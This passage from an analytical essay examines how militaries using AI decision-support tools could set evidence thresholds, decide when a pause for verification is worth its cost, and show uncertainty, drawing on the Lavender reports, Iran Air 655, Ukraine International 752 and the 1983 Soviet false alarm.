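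The detector's accuracy is also unlikely to stay the same in practice. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. In one of its examples, a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. A system that met a 95% threshold in peacetime testing could therefore fall well short of it in a crisis, when both the places and people's behaviour may be unfamiliar.

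### What volume does

A 95% threshold, which sounds strict for a single strike, allows an expected 50 errors across 1,000 strikes that each just meet it. The expected number falls to ten at 99% and one at 99.9%. Even at 99.9%, there is a 63% chance of at least one error if the errors are independent.

US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. A commander who approved 1,000 targets that each only just reached 95% certainty would be accepting about 50 errors. That is not an estimate of the errors made that day, because nobody has published how sure the planners were of each target, and many were probably well above any minimum.

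By the formula, such an operation would have no net benefit. A 95% threshold implies H = 19B. The 950 correct strikes would avoid losses of 950B, and the 50 wrong ones would cause harm of 50 × 19B, which is also 950B. For commanders, asking whether they would accept hitting 50 wrong buildings in exchange for 950 right ones is more useful than asking whether 95% feels certain.

The sum assumes that losses are additive, but they may not be. A government can plausibly call one wrong strike an accident, but 50 in a day look like indifference and may bring new enemies into the war. If so, H grows with the number of strikes, and a large operation needs a higher threshold than a small one. Errors may also cluster, because one neglected database can supply hundreds of entries.

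### What the law requires

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not in military use. Article 57 requires precautions, including feasible steps to verify that a target is military.

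By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Protocol I, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party, so the treaty itself bound neither side at Minab. Customary law, which develops from what states do out of a sense of legal duty, still binds them, but lawyers disagree about whether it includes the rule on doubt. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, call the question unsettled in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). Schmitt and Schauss report that an international group of experts on cyber operations accepted the rule for persons but could not agree about objects.

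The protocol also doesn't specify how much doubt should rule out an attack. Its negotiators left the question open, and Schmitt and Schauss point out that states have long attacked some targets despite some doubt. National manuals set different standards. Under the British manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", and this rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. Under Norway's, the degree of doubt is weighed against the consequences of not attacking, which is nearly the threshold formula put into words.

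US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq used a standard called positive identification, defined as "reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target". Schmitt and Schauss think the word "positive" causes confusion because it suggests a fixed level of certainty, whereas the level the law requires varies with the circumstances.

From 2013, US counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities had to meet a stricter standard of "near certainty", both about the target and that no non-combatants would be hurt. Requiring both makes the standard more demanding, since an officer who is 95% sure of each, independently, is only about 90% sure of both. This was a policy that presidents could change, but the formula helps explain it. Far from a battlefield, a suspect is less likely to be about to attack anyone, so B is often modest, while killing bystanders in a country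 that isn't at war is very damaging politically.

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former Army intelligence officer, has proposed evidence standards that rise in a similar way, borrowed from US criminal procedure and the civil courts. Attacking enemy soldiers and equipment in a conventional war would require only reasonable suspicion. Attacking objects normally in civilian use would require probable cause, and attacking civilians thought to be taking part in the fighting would require a preponderance of the evidence. He suggests something like clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets outside active hostilities.

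In July 2023, the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The 2015 edition had denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, arguing that one would demand more certainty than "the realities of war" allow. The revision also added a section on feasible ways to verify targets. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, described the new presumption as a legal duty but stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity conflicts.

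Under the revised manual, commanders need an honest and genuine belief that the target is military, and mere speculation is not enough, but the law of war does not require them to apply a "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on circumstances such as the time available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. The manual lists the main factors in H and B but leaves each commander to combine them.

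Corn welcomes the presumption but doubts that it will have much effect. In another post from Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, he compares it with the presumption of innocence, which would mean almost nothing to a jury that didn't know about proof beyond reasonable doubt. He also worries that "good faith" describes the commander's state of mind and leaves out whether the facts would have convinced a reasonable person. This is a particular problem with decision-support software, because an officer with automation bias sincerely believes what is on the screen. Good faith alone would therefore excuse the mistake that crisis mode is meant to prevent.

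Nasu and Watts raise the opposite objection. The treaty presumes civilian status only in cases of doubt, whereas the revised manual seems to presume it in every case, and they ask whether this will make soldiers hesitate. They also recall the earlier edition's warning that enemies could exploit a presumption by mixing with civilians. A published crisis threshold would carry a similar risk, because an opponent who knew the number would know how much ambiguity to create. That seems a good reason to keep the exact numbers classified, but not to do without them.

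How much verification a military can do also depends partly on its staff. In early 2025 US Central Command asked to keep all its civilian-harm specialists, and a memo warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, published in August 2026, reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gutted the civilian protection programme anyway, but that it might soon return in part.

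These rules don't require a military to adopt a numerical threshold, but they allow one as long as a commander who meets it still fulfils the legal duties. The near-certainty policy is a precedent for a government holding its forces to a stricter standard than it thinks the law requires.

### The claims about Lavender

The best-known allegations about cursory review of AI output concern Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the account, which relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, on 3 April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). According to the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male, although they knew that the system made errors in about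 10% of cases. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets.

An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the Israel Defense Forces confirmed that intelligence officers use AI but said that its output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a brief digest of press coverage, adds that the military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that it reviews targets carefully before strikes. Nover notes that the military's statement did not deny that Lavender exists.

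The two sides' accounts are partly compatible, since an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has formally made the decision. They contradict each other on whether software identified militants and whether the reviews were careful, and no public record settles either point. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that people without privileged access will find it difficult to determine exactly what part such a system played in a particular strike. The 20-second and 10% figures are best treated as claims by people who say they did the work.

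If the claims are right, reviewing all 37,000 people would have taken one officer about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of them would have been on the list by mistake. Being on the list did not necessarily mean being struck, so this is not a count of deaths. An error rate of 10% meets the threshold only if killing the wrong person is at most nine times as bad as leaving a militant alone. That ratio is hard to defend for junior fighters, whose deaths change little. Schmitt and Schauss argue more generally that a degree of doubt that might be acceptable when the target is the enemy's command and control might not be when it is a low-level fighter.

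The reported check would also have done little to lower the error rate, because confirming that a target is male can only catch errors in which the target is a woman. Suppose that ten of every hundred people were marked in error and one of those ten was a woman. Removing her would leave nine errors among 99 people, lowering the error rate from 10% to about 9%. Spending longer on the same detail would have made no difference, but briefly checking a separate source about the person's role might have.

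### False precision and inflated scores

One objection is that all these numbers are invented. This is right, and no staff officer will ever measure H. Schmitt and Schauss, who wrote down an inequality, also say that nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically, and they warn readers not to apply their formulas mechanically.

However, the formula works fairly well even with rough inputs. Someone who thinks a wrong strike is between 10 and 20 times as bad as a missed target gets a threshold between 91% and 95%. That is still the difference between nine errors per hundred and five, but the range is narrow enough to debate. Verbal standards contain the same uncertainty, but it is harder to notice. Two officers can both report "reasonable certainty" when one means 70% and the other 95%.

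Acting on a confidence score also implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error would be. In an ICRC example of the kind of output developers have in mind, a system predicts with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and recommends hitting it with long-range artillery. Acting on 85% makes sense only if striking the wrong vehicle is less than about six times as bad as missing a tank. If nobody in the chain of command has set a threshold, whoever designed the software has in effect set one.

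False precision is a more serious problem for p, especially when the claim is about the future. Probasco and colleagues compare some military questions to a coin toss, where thousands of throws will establish that the odds are even but won't help anyone predict the next throw. A closer look can often settle whether a building is a barracks today, but it may not settle whether the enemy will move in next week. The law allows attacks on some civilian objects because of their intended future use, so staffs have to make such forecasts. A flat 95% rule would either block nearly all of these attacks or teach people to write down 95% when nobody could be that sure. It would be more honest to specify which present facts must be established before anyone acts on a forecast, for example that troops have begun moving equipment into the building.

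People would have reasons to inflate target scores as well as forecasts. If 95% unlocks the "Approve" button, anyone who wants the strike to go ahead has a reason to turn 92% into 95%. Software companies have a similar incentive, because a product whose scores rarely reach the threshold will look useless. If targets that deserve 90% routinely get 95%, the expected errors double from five in a hundred to ten. This would be hard to detect. Over 20 strikes, the expected number of errors would rise only from one to two, which could easily be chance, and someone would first have to find out what each object had really been. A cluster of scores just above 95% would be an earlier warning of inflation.

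It would help to have different people find the target and authorise the strike, as Talbert recommends where staffing allows. He would also have the software withhold its confidence figure until the analyst has recorded a judgment, since people tend to anchor on a number they have already seen. Not telling analysts the threshold would prevent them from aiming for it, but would not protect against a vendor who has adjusted the software.

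A better protection is to use the threshold to set evidence requirements and then enforce them. In the example of the 10,000 objects, one check gave 49%, two independent checks gave 94% and three gave 99.7%. A force that wanted roughly 95% could require two independent sources, at least one of them recent, and a third when a mistake would be especially grave. An officer can change 92% to 95% by typing, but inventing yesterday's drone flight is much harder because other people keep the flight log. The rule would have to count documents with the same origin as one source, or a reformatted chatbot answer like the one about the Chinese ship could pass as a second. Someone would also have to keep measuring the error rates and the share of real targets. If that share fell from 5% to 1% during a campaign, two checks that gave 94% at the start would give only about 77%.

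## How much time is there, and when is waiting worth its cost?

A rule that requires two independent sources takes time to satisfy, because someone has to find the second source or wait for it. Meanwhile, a real target may leave or an attack may land. The time available ranges from a few seconds to days, depending on the decision.

### Time budgets

The time for checking is always shorter than the time until the target leaves or the missile hits. Suppose a launcher will stay in place for 30 minutes. If analysts take ten minutes to recognise it and an aircraft needs 15 to reach it, five minutes remain for everything else.

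| Decision | Time before it is too late | Checks that can fit |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate strike | Hours to days | New imagery, a second source, legal and civilian-harm review |
| Dynamic strike | Usually minutes | Another sensor already nearby, a call to another headquarters |
| Response to a nuclear warning | Under 30 minutes from launch to impact | A different type of sensor that is already running |
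| Defence against a missile at short range | Seconds | Data already on the screen, rules set beforehand |

Deliberate strikes leave the most time for checks, since even the last review normally comes a day or two before the strike. For dynamic strikes, *JP 3-60* lists the steps as find, fix, track, target and engage, and any check has to fit between them.

The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* separates the slow targeting process from the fast, dynamic one by whether there is time to put the target into a plan, and calls it a mistake to separate them by whether the target is fixed or moving. A barracks that analysts identify too late for the plan can therefore go through the dynamic process, even though it will still be there next week. In crisis mode, the length of the pause should depend on how soon the target could disappear, whichever process it is in.

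In missile defence, time really is short. Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which worried the US Navy in the 1980s, could be launched with only a few minutes' notice and had a flight time of "a matter of seconds". That leaves no time to consult a second headquarters. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, point out that automated self-defence could even start a war without any human decision. People can deliberate only beforehand, when they decide what such a system may do.

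*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) puts the usual time from nuclear launch to impact at under 30 minutes. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster processing will leave leaders more of that time. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini doubt it, because even a very accurate system can occasionally report an attack that isn't happening, so somebody has to verify its output. If the software saves four minutes and verification takes five, leaders lose a minute. The objection is weaker if verification would be needed anyway, as with an older warning system that also makes mistakes.

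### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the event almost second by second from the ship's data tapes. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between first detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided, and effectively had less than one minute to make the decision.

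An operator wrongly announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. He had asked it for its identification code just after take-off, then left his equipment interrogating the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. The airport also served the military, and he probably picked up a code from a military aircraft on the ground. Later, as the airliner came within about 15 nautical miles, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's own system showed it climbing steadily the whole time.

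The crew did make some checks, but these were poor at telling an airliner from a fighter. An operator looked at the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late. The ship also broadcast repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, and the crew counted the lack of an answer against the aircraft. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency. A fighter on an attack run would probably have stayed silent too, so repeating the warning could do little to help the crew tell which it was.

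A better check would have taken a few seconds. At 380 knots, the airliner covered about half a nautical mile in five seconds. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had a console in front of him that showed the altitude. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, concluded that a quick look would have revealed the climb. The officer didn't look because he trusted his colleagues and, as he told the inquiry, "had no reason to doubt them."

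Rogers did delay firing. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. He fired roughly a minute and a half later, when it was about ten miles away. The investigators praised this restraint. But the gunboats occupied most of his attention during that time, and the new information he received was the false report that the aircraft was descending, so the crew's extra time did not improve what he knew.

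Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that the correct altitude would have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings during a battle. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", and Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system. Fogarty also called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. Nobody can know what Rogers would have done, but the aircraft would have flown only half a mile closer during a check, so the check was worth making even if it had just a modest chance of changing his mind.

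### Ukraine International Flight 752

The second case also involved an airliner climbing after takeoff from an airport in Iran, but this time Iranian forces fired on it. Early on 8 January 2020, Iran launched ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its air defences waited for a counterstrike. About four hours later, a unit of the Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard.

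The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) sets out the timeline, much of it from Iran's own report. The operator classified the aircraft as a threat at 06:13:56. He allegedly tried to contact his coordination centre at 06:14:19, and fired at 06:14:39 without an answer. An Iranian general said that the operator had "10 seconds to decide", but by this timeline he took 43 seconds, 20 of them after the alleged call.

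His mistake apparently began with the launcher's alignment, which was off by 105 degrees according to Iran's final report (an earlier Iranian report gave 107, as DW noted). The airliner was coming from the airport to the southeast, but it would have appeared to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The Canadian team's experts said this fault shouldn't have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or made a climbing aircraft appear level. But they didn't know how precisely this unit displayed altitude, so it isn't certain how obvious the contradiction was.

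The most useful check would have been an answer from the coordination centre. According to Janes (2020), the centre had cleared the flight for take-off only four minutes before the operator's alleged call, so it might have recognised the aircraft and realised that the launcher was misaligned. The Canadian team could not confirm that the operator made the call. It thought it very unlikely that he had authority to fire without approval, and it found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he had no approval. If Iran's account is correct, a mandatory check already existed, and he skipped it when nobody answered.

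Crisis mode would need a rule for when an operator asks for permission to fire and gets no answer. The obvious rule is not to launch, and the software could enforce this by locking the launcher. But this kind of launcher has a range of 12 to 16 km, which a cruise missile flying at 900 km/h would cover in 48 to 64 seconds. If the radio failed during a real attack, a locked launcher could leave the unit and whatever it was defending to be destroyed. Any exception for a broken radio would also have unlocked the launcher on the night Flight 752 was shot down, if the operator's call really did fail.

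Checking earlier would have had a much smaller downside. Iran says the launcher became misaligned when it moved 100 metres at 04:54. Four airliners left the same airport between 05:00 and 05:39, and comparing any of them with the launcher's display could have exposed the error. Iran also says the unit was on standby until 06:07, which would mean its operator couldn't have seen those flights. The Canadian team found that hard to believe of a force on its highest alert. Even if it is true, the start-up procedure could have included an alignment test.

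The Canadian team mostly blamed decisions that senior officials had hours to make. Those officials placed missile units next to an international airport but kept the airspace over Tehran open and did not warn airlines. Closing the airspace for the night would have been expensive and disruptive, but the operator would not have had to tell an airliner from a cruise missile in 43 seconds.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

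Holding back was right on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported the launch of one US missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no authority to launch anything, but he had to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm. The warning appears to have come from sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites detected as missile exhaust.

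Petrov had minutes at most. Ground radar offered an independent check, but it could not detect the supposed missiles until they rose above the horizon. He reported a false alarm before that check was possible, and the radars later found nothing. By his later account, he thought a surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system because it was new.

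In the threshold formula, B is only the loss that acting would prevent, so a small chance of a nuclear attack does not justify a response just because the attack would be an almost unlimited loss. Soviet missiles launched in reply would not have stopped US missiles already in flight. Launching early might have saved some Soviet weapons from destruction in their silos, which is a much smaller benefit than saving the country. H was the nuclear war that launching on a false alarm would have started. The threshold for launching on warning was therefore extremely high, and five blips on a new system fell far short of it.

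Petrov's judgement was good, but his success doesn't show that waiting is right for every warning. If the attack had been real, waiting for radar would have used up a large part of the time available to respond. RSIS pairs his case with one from 1995, when Russian leaders had to decide whether a rocket launched from Norway was a threat. Petrov and the Russian leaders both had some time to interpret the warning, and very fast warning and response could remove that time.

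### When to stop gathering evidence

People in these situations can usually act, drop the matter or gather more evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for such choices during the Second World War, when inspectors wanted to test as few munitions as possible before accepting or rejecting a batch. His sequential test sets an upper and a lower bound. Each new piece of evidence moves the probability up or down, and testing stops once the probability crosses either bound.

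Suppose an object is equally likely to be a missile store or a food depot, and each independent check gives the right answer 90% of the time. One answer of "missile store" raises the probability that it is one to 90%. A second raises it to almost 99%, while a contrary answer returns it to 50%. Suppose also that checking stops when one answer is two ahead of the other. The first two checks agree 82% of the time, so most cases end there, and the average is 2.4 checks. The final answer is wrong 1.2% of the time. Always making three checks and taking the majority would take more checks on average and be wrong 2.8% of the time.

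A fixed number of checks wastes time on easy cases and stops too soon on hard ones. A mandatory pause that always lasts ten minutes has the same fault.

Wald's original test has no deadline and the same penalty for each further check. When a launcher may drive off, the penalty for waiting is larger and the bounds move closer together. An officer would then strike on somewhat weaker evidence than she would with unlimited time, and would also give up on a doubtful object sooner. At the deadline the bounds meet at the ordinary evidence threshold, because she has to choose using whatever she knows.

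### A worked example

Let H = 9 and B = 1, so that the threshold is 90%. Count holding back as zero. Striking a real target is then worth 1 and striking a wrong object is worth −9, so if the object is a real target with probability p,

value of striking now = p − 9(1 − p).

At p = 0.80 this is 0.80 − 1.80 = **−1.0**. An officer who had to choose immediately should hold back.

Now suppose she can order a check that confirms 90% of real targets and 10% of false ones, and she will strike only if it confirms the target. Let q be the chance that a real target escapes before the check is finished. There is a 72% chance that the object is real and the check confirms it (0.80 × 0.90), but she benefits only if it hasn't escaped. There is a 2% chance that the object is false and the check confirms it anyway (0.20 × 0.10), which costs 9 each time. Therefore

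value of waiting = **0.72(1 − q) − 0.18**.

If the target can't escape, waiting is worth 0.54. It remains better than holding back until q reaches 75%.

At p = 0.95, striking now is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.855(1 − q) − 0.045, which is 0.81 if the target can't escape (q = 0). Waiting is still better than striking now if q is below about 36%.

The less certain officer can accept a greater risk of losing the target because she wouldn't strike now anyway. She gains nothing by not waiting, so waiting can be worthwhile even when the target has a high chance of escaping. The officer who is 95% sure already has a strike worth making, and she risks losing its value if she waits.

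We can convert these limits to minutes. Suppose half of all launchers leave within 20 minutes, and half of the rest leave in the next 20. A check is then worth making if it takes less than 40 minutes at p = 0.80, or less than 13 minutes at p = 0.95. For a building, escape sets no practical limit, although the need for surprise or the timing of a wider operation may.

The same calculation shows the bounds closing in. For a single check of this quality:

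| Chance that a real target escapes during the check | Hold back below | Check first between | Strike now above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% and 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 25% | 57% | 57% and 96% | 96% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% and 94% | 94% |
| 75% | 80% | 80% and 91% | 91% |
| 89% | 90% | no gap left | 90% |

When the target can't escape, even an officer who is 98% sure should check first. If the target has an 89% chance of escaping, checking is no longer worthwhile, however sure the officer is.

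### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that the check brings new and independent information. If a second analyst only rereads the same database entry, an officer who was 80% sure is still 80% sure, striking is still worth −1.0, and the delay has given a real target time to escape.

Partly independent checks can fail too. Suppose the check still confirms 90% of real targets but also confirms half of the false targets, perhaps because both analysts use the same blurred photograph. At p = 0.80, waiting and then striking only if the check confirms the target is worth 0.72(1 − q) − 0.90, which is negative even if the target can't escape. She would do better not to strike, whatever the check said. The check is useful to her only if it wrongly confirms fewer than 40% of false targets.

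The example also assumes that the two losses are known, that the officer can make only one check, and that a strike on a place the target has already left does no harm. The last assumption would be false if the launcher had been parked beside a house. The example also assumes that a harmless object stays where it is. If a food truck might drive away during the check, waiting looks a little better, because the truck might be gone before a mistaken strike.

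Self-defence changes the figures a great deal, because q becomes the chance that the object attacks successfully during the check. Suppose that losing the ship would be as bad as shooting down an airliner, so H and B are both 1. An officer who is 80% sure then gains 0.6 by firing at once, and the same check is worth making only if q is below about 14%. A long pause would therefore have been hard to justify aboard the Vincennes. A look at the console would still clearly have been worthwhile, because the chance of a successful attack in those few seconds was tiny.

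People can also lower q while they wait. A drone kept above a launcher can follow it if it leaves its hiding place, and moving an aircraft closer shortens the time between a decision and a strike. But such steps may alarm the other side. RSIS suggests asking whether a response is visible, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later options. An internal alert does well on all four. Sending aircraft towards a rival's ship is visible and may be hard to call off without seeming to back down.

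### Three uses of a pause

People can use a pause to collect data, reconsider data they already have, or let somebody else object. These uses need different arrangements, but a rule that sets only the length of the pause leaves open which of them should happen.

Collecting data requires a source that can provide it in time. The operator who fired at Flight 752 needed a working link to the coordination centre, and Petrov's superiors needed ground radar. If no such source exists, waiting for data only raises q. A good rule would therefore specify both the source and the time, for example by holding a strike until the next drone pass.

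Reconsidering the evidence can help even when no new information will arrive. Aboard the Vincennes, the correct altitude was already on the screen, and the air-threat adviser needed a reason to look at it. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who helped the inquiry suggested that the petty officer who reported the descent had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Listening to his reports for a few more seconds would have made matters worse. A specific prompt, such as asking the adviser to read the altitude aloud from his own console, would have been useful.

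Objections need a person who disagrees and a decision-maker who has to respond. One officer aboard the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the engagement continued. On a nearby frigate, USS Sides, two crew members remembered identifying the aircraft as a pilgrimage flight and telling their tactical officer, but he did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain had separately judged that the aircraft was no threat to his own ship. At least three people across the two ships had come close to the truth, but none of them stopped the launch.

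A superior who is asked for approval may have no basis for objecting. Rogers told the admiral commanding the US task force that he intended to fire at an F-14, and the admiral agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The U.S. Department of Defense's inquiry found that the admiral had no usable live data link, so he could not check the identification. His approval gave the decision more authority but added no evidence that the aircraft was an F-14. A commander who approves a target on Maven after seeing only the summary that the officer below has seen would likewise add no evidence.

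### Why a decision can feel more urgent than it is

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish an inherent shortage of time from an induced one. A missile in flight creates an inherent shortage because the people it is aimed at cannot slow it down. An organisation induces a shortage when it makes people decide faster than the situation requires.

Their example is the Israeli military's reported use of AI to generate targets in Gaza. According to anonymous officials quoted in the Israeli press, the number of targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. If that is accurate, much of the pressure came from the number of targets awaiting review and the way the military measured performance. One reviewer working through 100 targets in an eight-hour shift would have almost five minutes for each,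 and five reviewers sharing them would have 24. The time available to check a suspected weapons store in a fixed building depended at least as much on how many reviewers the military assigned as on anything happening inside the building.

Software can create pressure to hurry without anyone intending it. A list of 100 waiting recommendations looks like a backlog, even if 90 of the targets will be in the same place tomorrow. Fear of blame adds to the pressure. Amoroso and colleagues note that an officer who overrides the system may be blamed personally if that goes wrong, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. Accepting quickly is then safer for the officer's career, even if it puts people near the target at greater risk.

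Warnings of an attack can also make crews think they have less time than they do. US crews in the Gulf had heard that Iran might do something over the Fourth of July weekend. Iranian air-defence units had received several alerts about incoming cruise missiles before Flight 752 took off, and their general described "fingers hovering over buttons". An alert is a legitimate reason to consider an unknown aircraft more likely to be hostile, but it doesn't indicate how quickly that aircraft could do harm. A crew that expects to be hit at any moment can easily treat every contact as if they had only ten seconds to act.

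A person can also run short of attention while there is still time. Rogers knew about the aircraft for about four minutes, but he was directing a gun battle while his ship turned so sharply that books and equipment fell on the floor. An officer whose only job was to doubt the identification would have helped him more than an extra minute. Crist noted that the ship's best air-warfare officer had moved to a seat beside the captain and someone inexperienced had taken his old post, which removed a double check.

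The simplest way to test an apparent deadline is to ask what would be lost if the decision came an hour later. In the launcher example, 87.5% of real targets would be gone, so the urgency is real. For the building in Minab, planners could have cited the loss of surprise across the whole operation, but they would have had trouble naming anything that would happen at this one building in that hour. If the staff can't say what would be lost, the deadline probably comes from their own schedule, and their commander can move it.

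## How should the system show what it does not know?

An officer who has time for one more check needs to know which check to make. The ordinary screen in the warehouse example shows only an outlined building and 91%, which doesn't help her choose. The missing 9% could come from a blurred picture, an old record or a trick by the enemy, and each calls for a different check.

### How doubt gets lost

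Systems usually drop uncertainty in small steps that look harmless. Suppose an image classifier gives a building a 62% chance of being a missile store, a 30% chance of being a food depot and an 8% chance of being something else. The map has room for one label, so the software writes "missile store", just as it would at 99%.

A system hides more uncertainty when one program's label becomes another program's input. Say there is a 90% chance that a vehicle is a launcher, a 90% chance that, if so, it belongs to a particular brigade, and a 90% chance that, if both are true, the brigade is preparing to fire. The last program may report 90%, but the chance that all three claims are true is only about 73%. In his ICRC-commissioned report on decision-support software, Arthur Holland Michel warns that merging many analyses into one output can leave the user to decide only whether to rely on the system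 at all.

Summaries hide disagreement in a similar way. If two informants say a warehouse stores weapons and a third reports seeing sacks of flour going in, the summary "sources indicate weapons storage" omits the report that most needs following up. Maps hide imprecision. Holland Michel notes that early in the Iraq war the coordinates US forces used for strikes were often accurate only to within 100 metres. With an error that large, a target shown as a single point could be anywhere in a circle of about three hectares. Maps also make old data look new, because a screen that has just refreshed seems current even when the record behind an icon is ten years old.

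Language models write fluent prose, which sounds confident whether the evidence is strong or weak. The reformatted report on the Chinese ship gained authority in a similar way. Probasco and colleagues add that these models can invent a reason that fits what the user expects, and cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

### What a confidence score can capture

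A classifier's confidence score mostly reflects how closely an object matches the classifier's training examples, so it captures some reasons for doubt much better than others.

| Reason for doubt | Example | Does the score capture it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the data | Haze blurs the image | Mostly, if the system is well calibrated | Another image |
| Ignorance of the model | It has learned from only a few launchers of this type | Partly | Comparing several models, or more examples |
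| Unfamiliar conditions | The first snow of the winter | Often not | A warning that the input is unlike the training data |
| Deliberate deception | An inflatable launcher | No, and a good decoy raises it | A different type of sensor |

Comparing models helps show what the system does not know, because models trained on slightly different examples tend to give different answers where the examples were few. But they may all give the same wrong answer about something that was absent from all their training data. A classifier trained to recognize only tanks, trucks and buses has to divide 100% of the probability among those three labels, even when the object is a combine harvester.

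Deception is worse, because the enemy is trying to produce a high score. Holland Michel's other examples are fake radio signals and fake online media. He also points out that when a sensor can't detect hidden objects, their absence from its data doesn't prove they aren't there. The percentages attached to objects on the screen don't account for objects the sensor missed.

Sometimes the question is unclear. *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) lists ambiguous prompts as a source of uncertainty in language-model answers, alongside unpredictable outcomes and gaps in the model's knowledge. "Is this building part of the naval compound?" could be a question about who built it, who owns the land or who uses it today. In Minab, the answer depended on which of these the person asking meant.

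### Calibration

A confidence score is useful for an evidence threshold only if it is well calibrated. To test calibration, somebody has to group past claims by their stated confidence and count how many in each group were true. Here are invented results for two systems:

| Stated confidence | Number of claims | True claims, well-calibrated system | True claims, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|
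| 60% | 100 | 60 | 52 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 65 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 80 |

A crisis threshold of 95% makes sense when a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target, and both systems' claims in the bottom row would pass it. If B is the loss from one missed target, acting on the overconfident system's 100 claims would avoid losses of 80B and cause harm of 20 × 19B, or 380B. Anyone with this table could fix the problem by displaying 80% instead of 95%. But making the table requires finding out what each object really was, which is hard in wartime, and the correction may stop working when conditions change.

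A well-calibrated system also has to discriminate, meaning that it gives true claims higher probabilities than false ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects with 500 real targets, a program that gave every object a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell which ones were targets.

In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI language model, predicted how likely learners were to get individual steps right. Its predictions were too high by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 when the researchers gave it more context. They also had almost no relation to which steps the learners got right, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.10. Yet repeated runs gave similar answers, with correlations of about 0.77. An officer who asked such a model the same question twice could easily mistake the second answer for confirmation.

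Predicting how students will perform is a narrow task, quite unlike identifying a cargo, and newer models may do better. But the result is a reason to measure a language model's calibration on military questions before showing its percentages to a commander.

### Showing a probability

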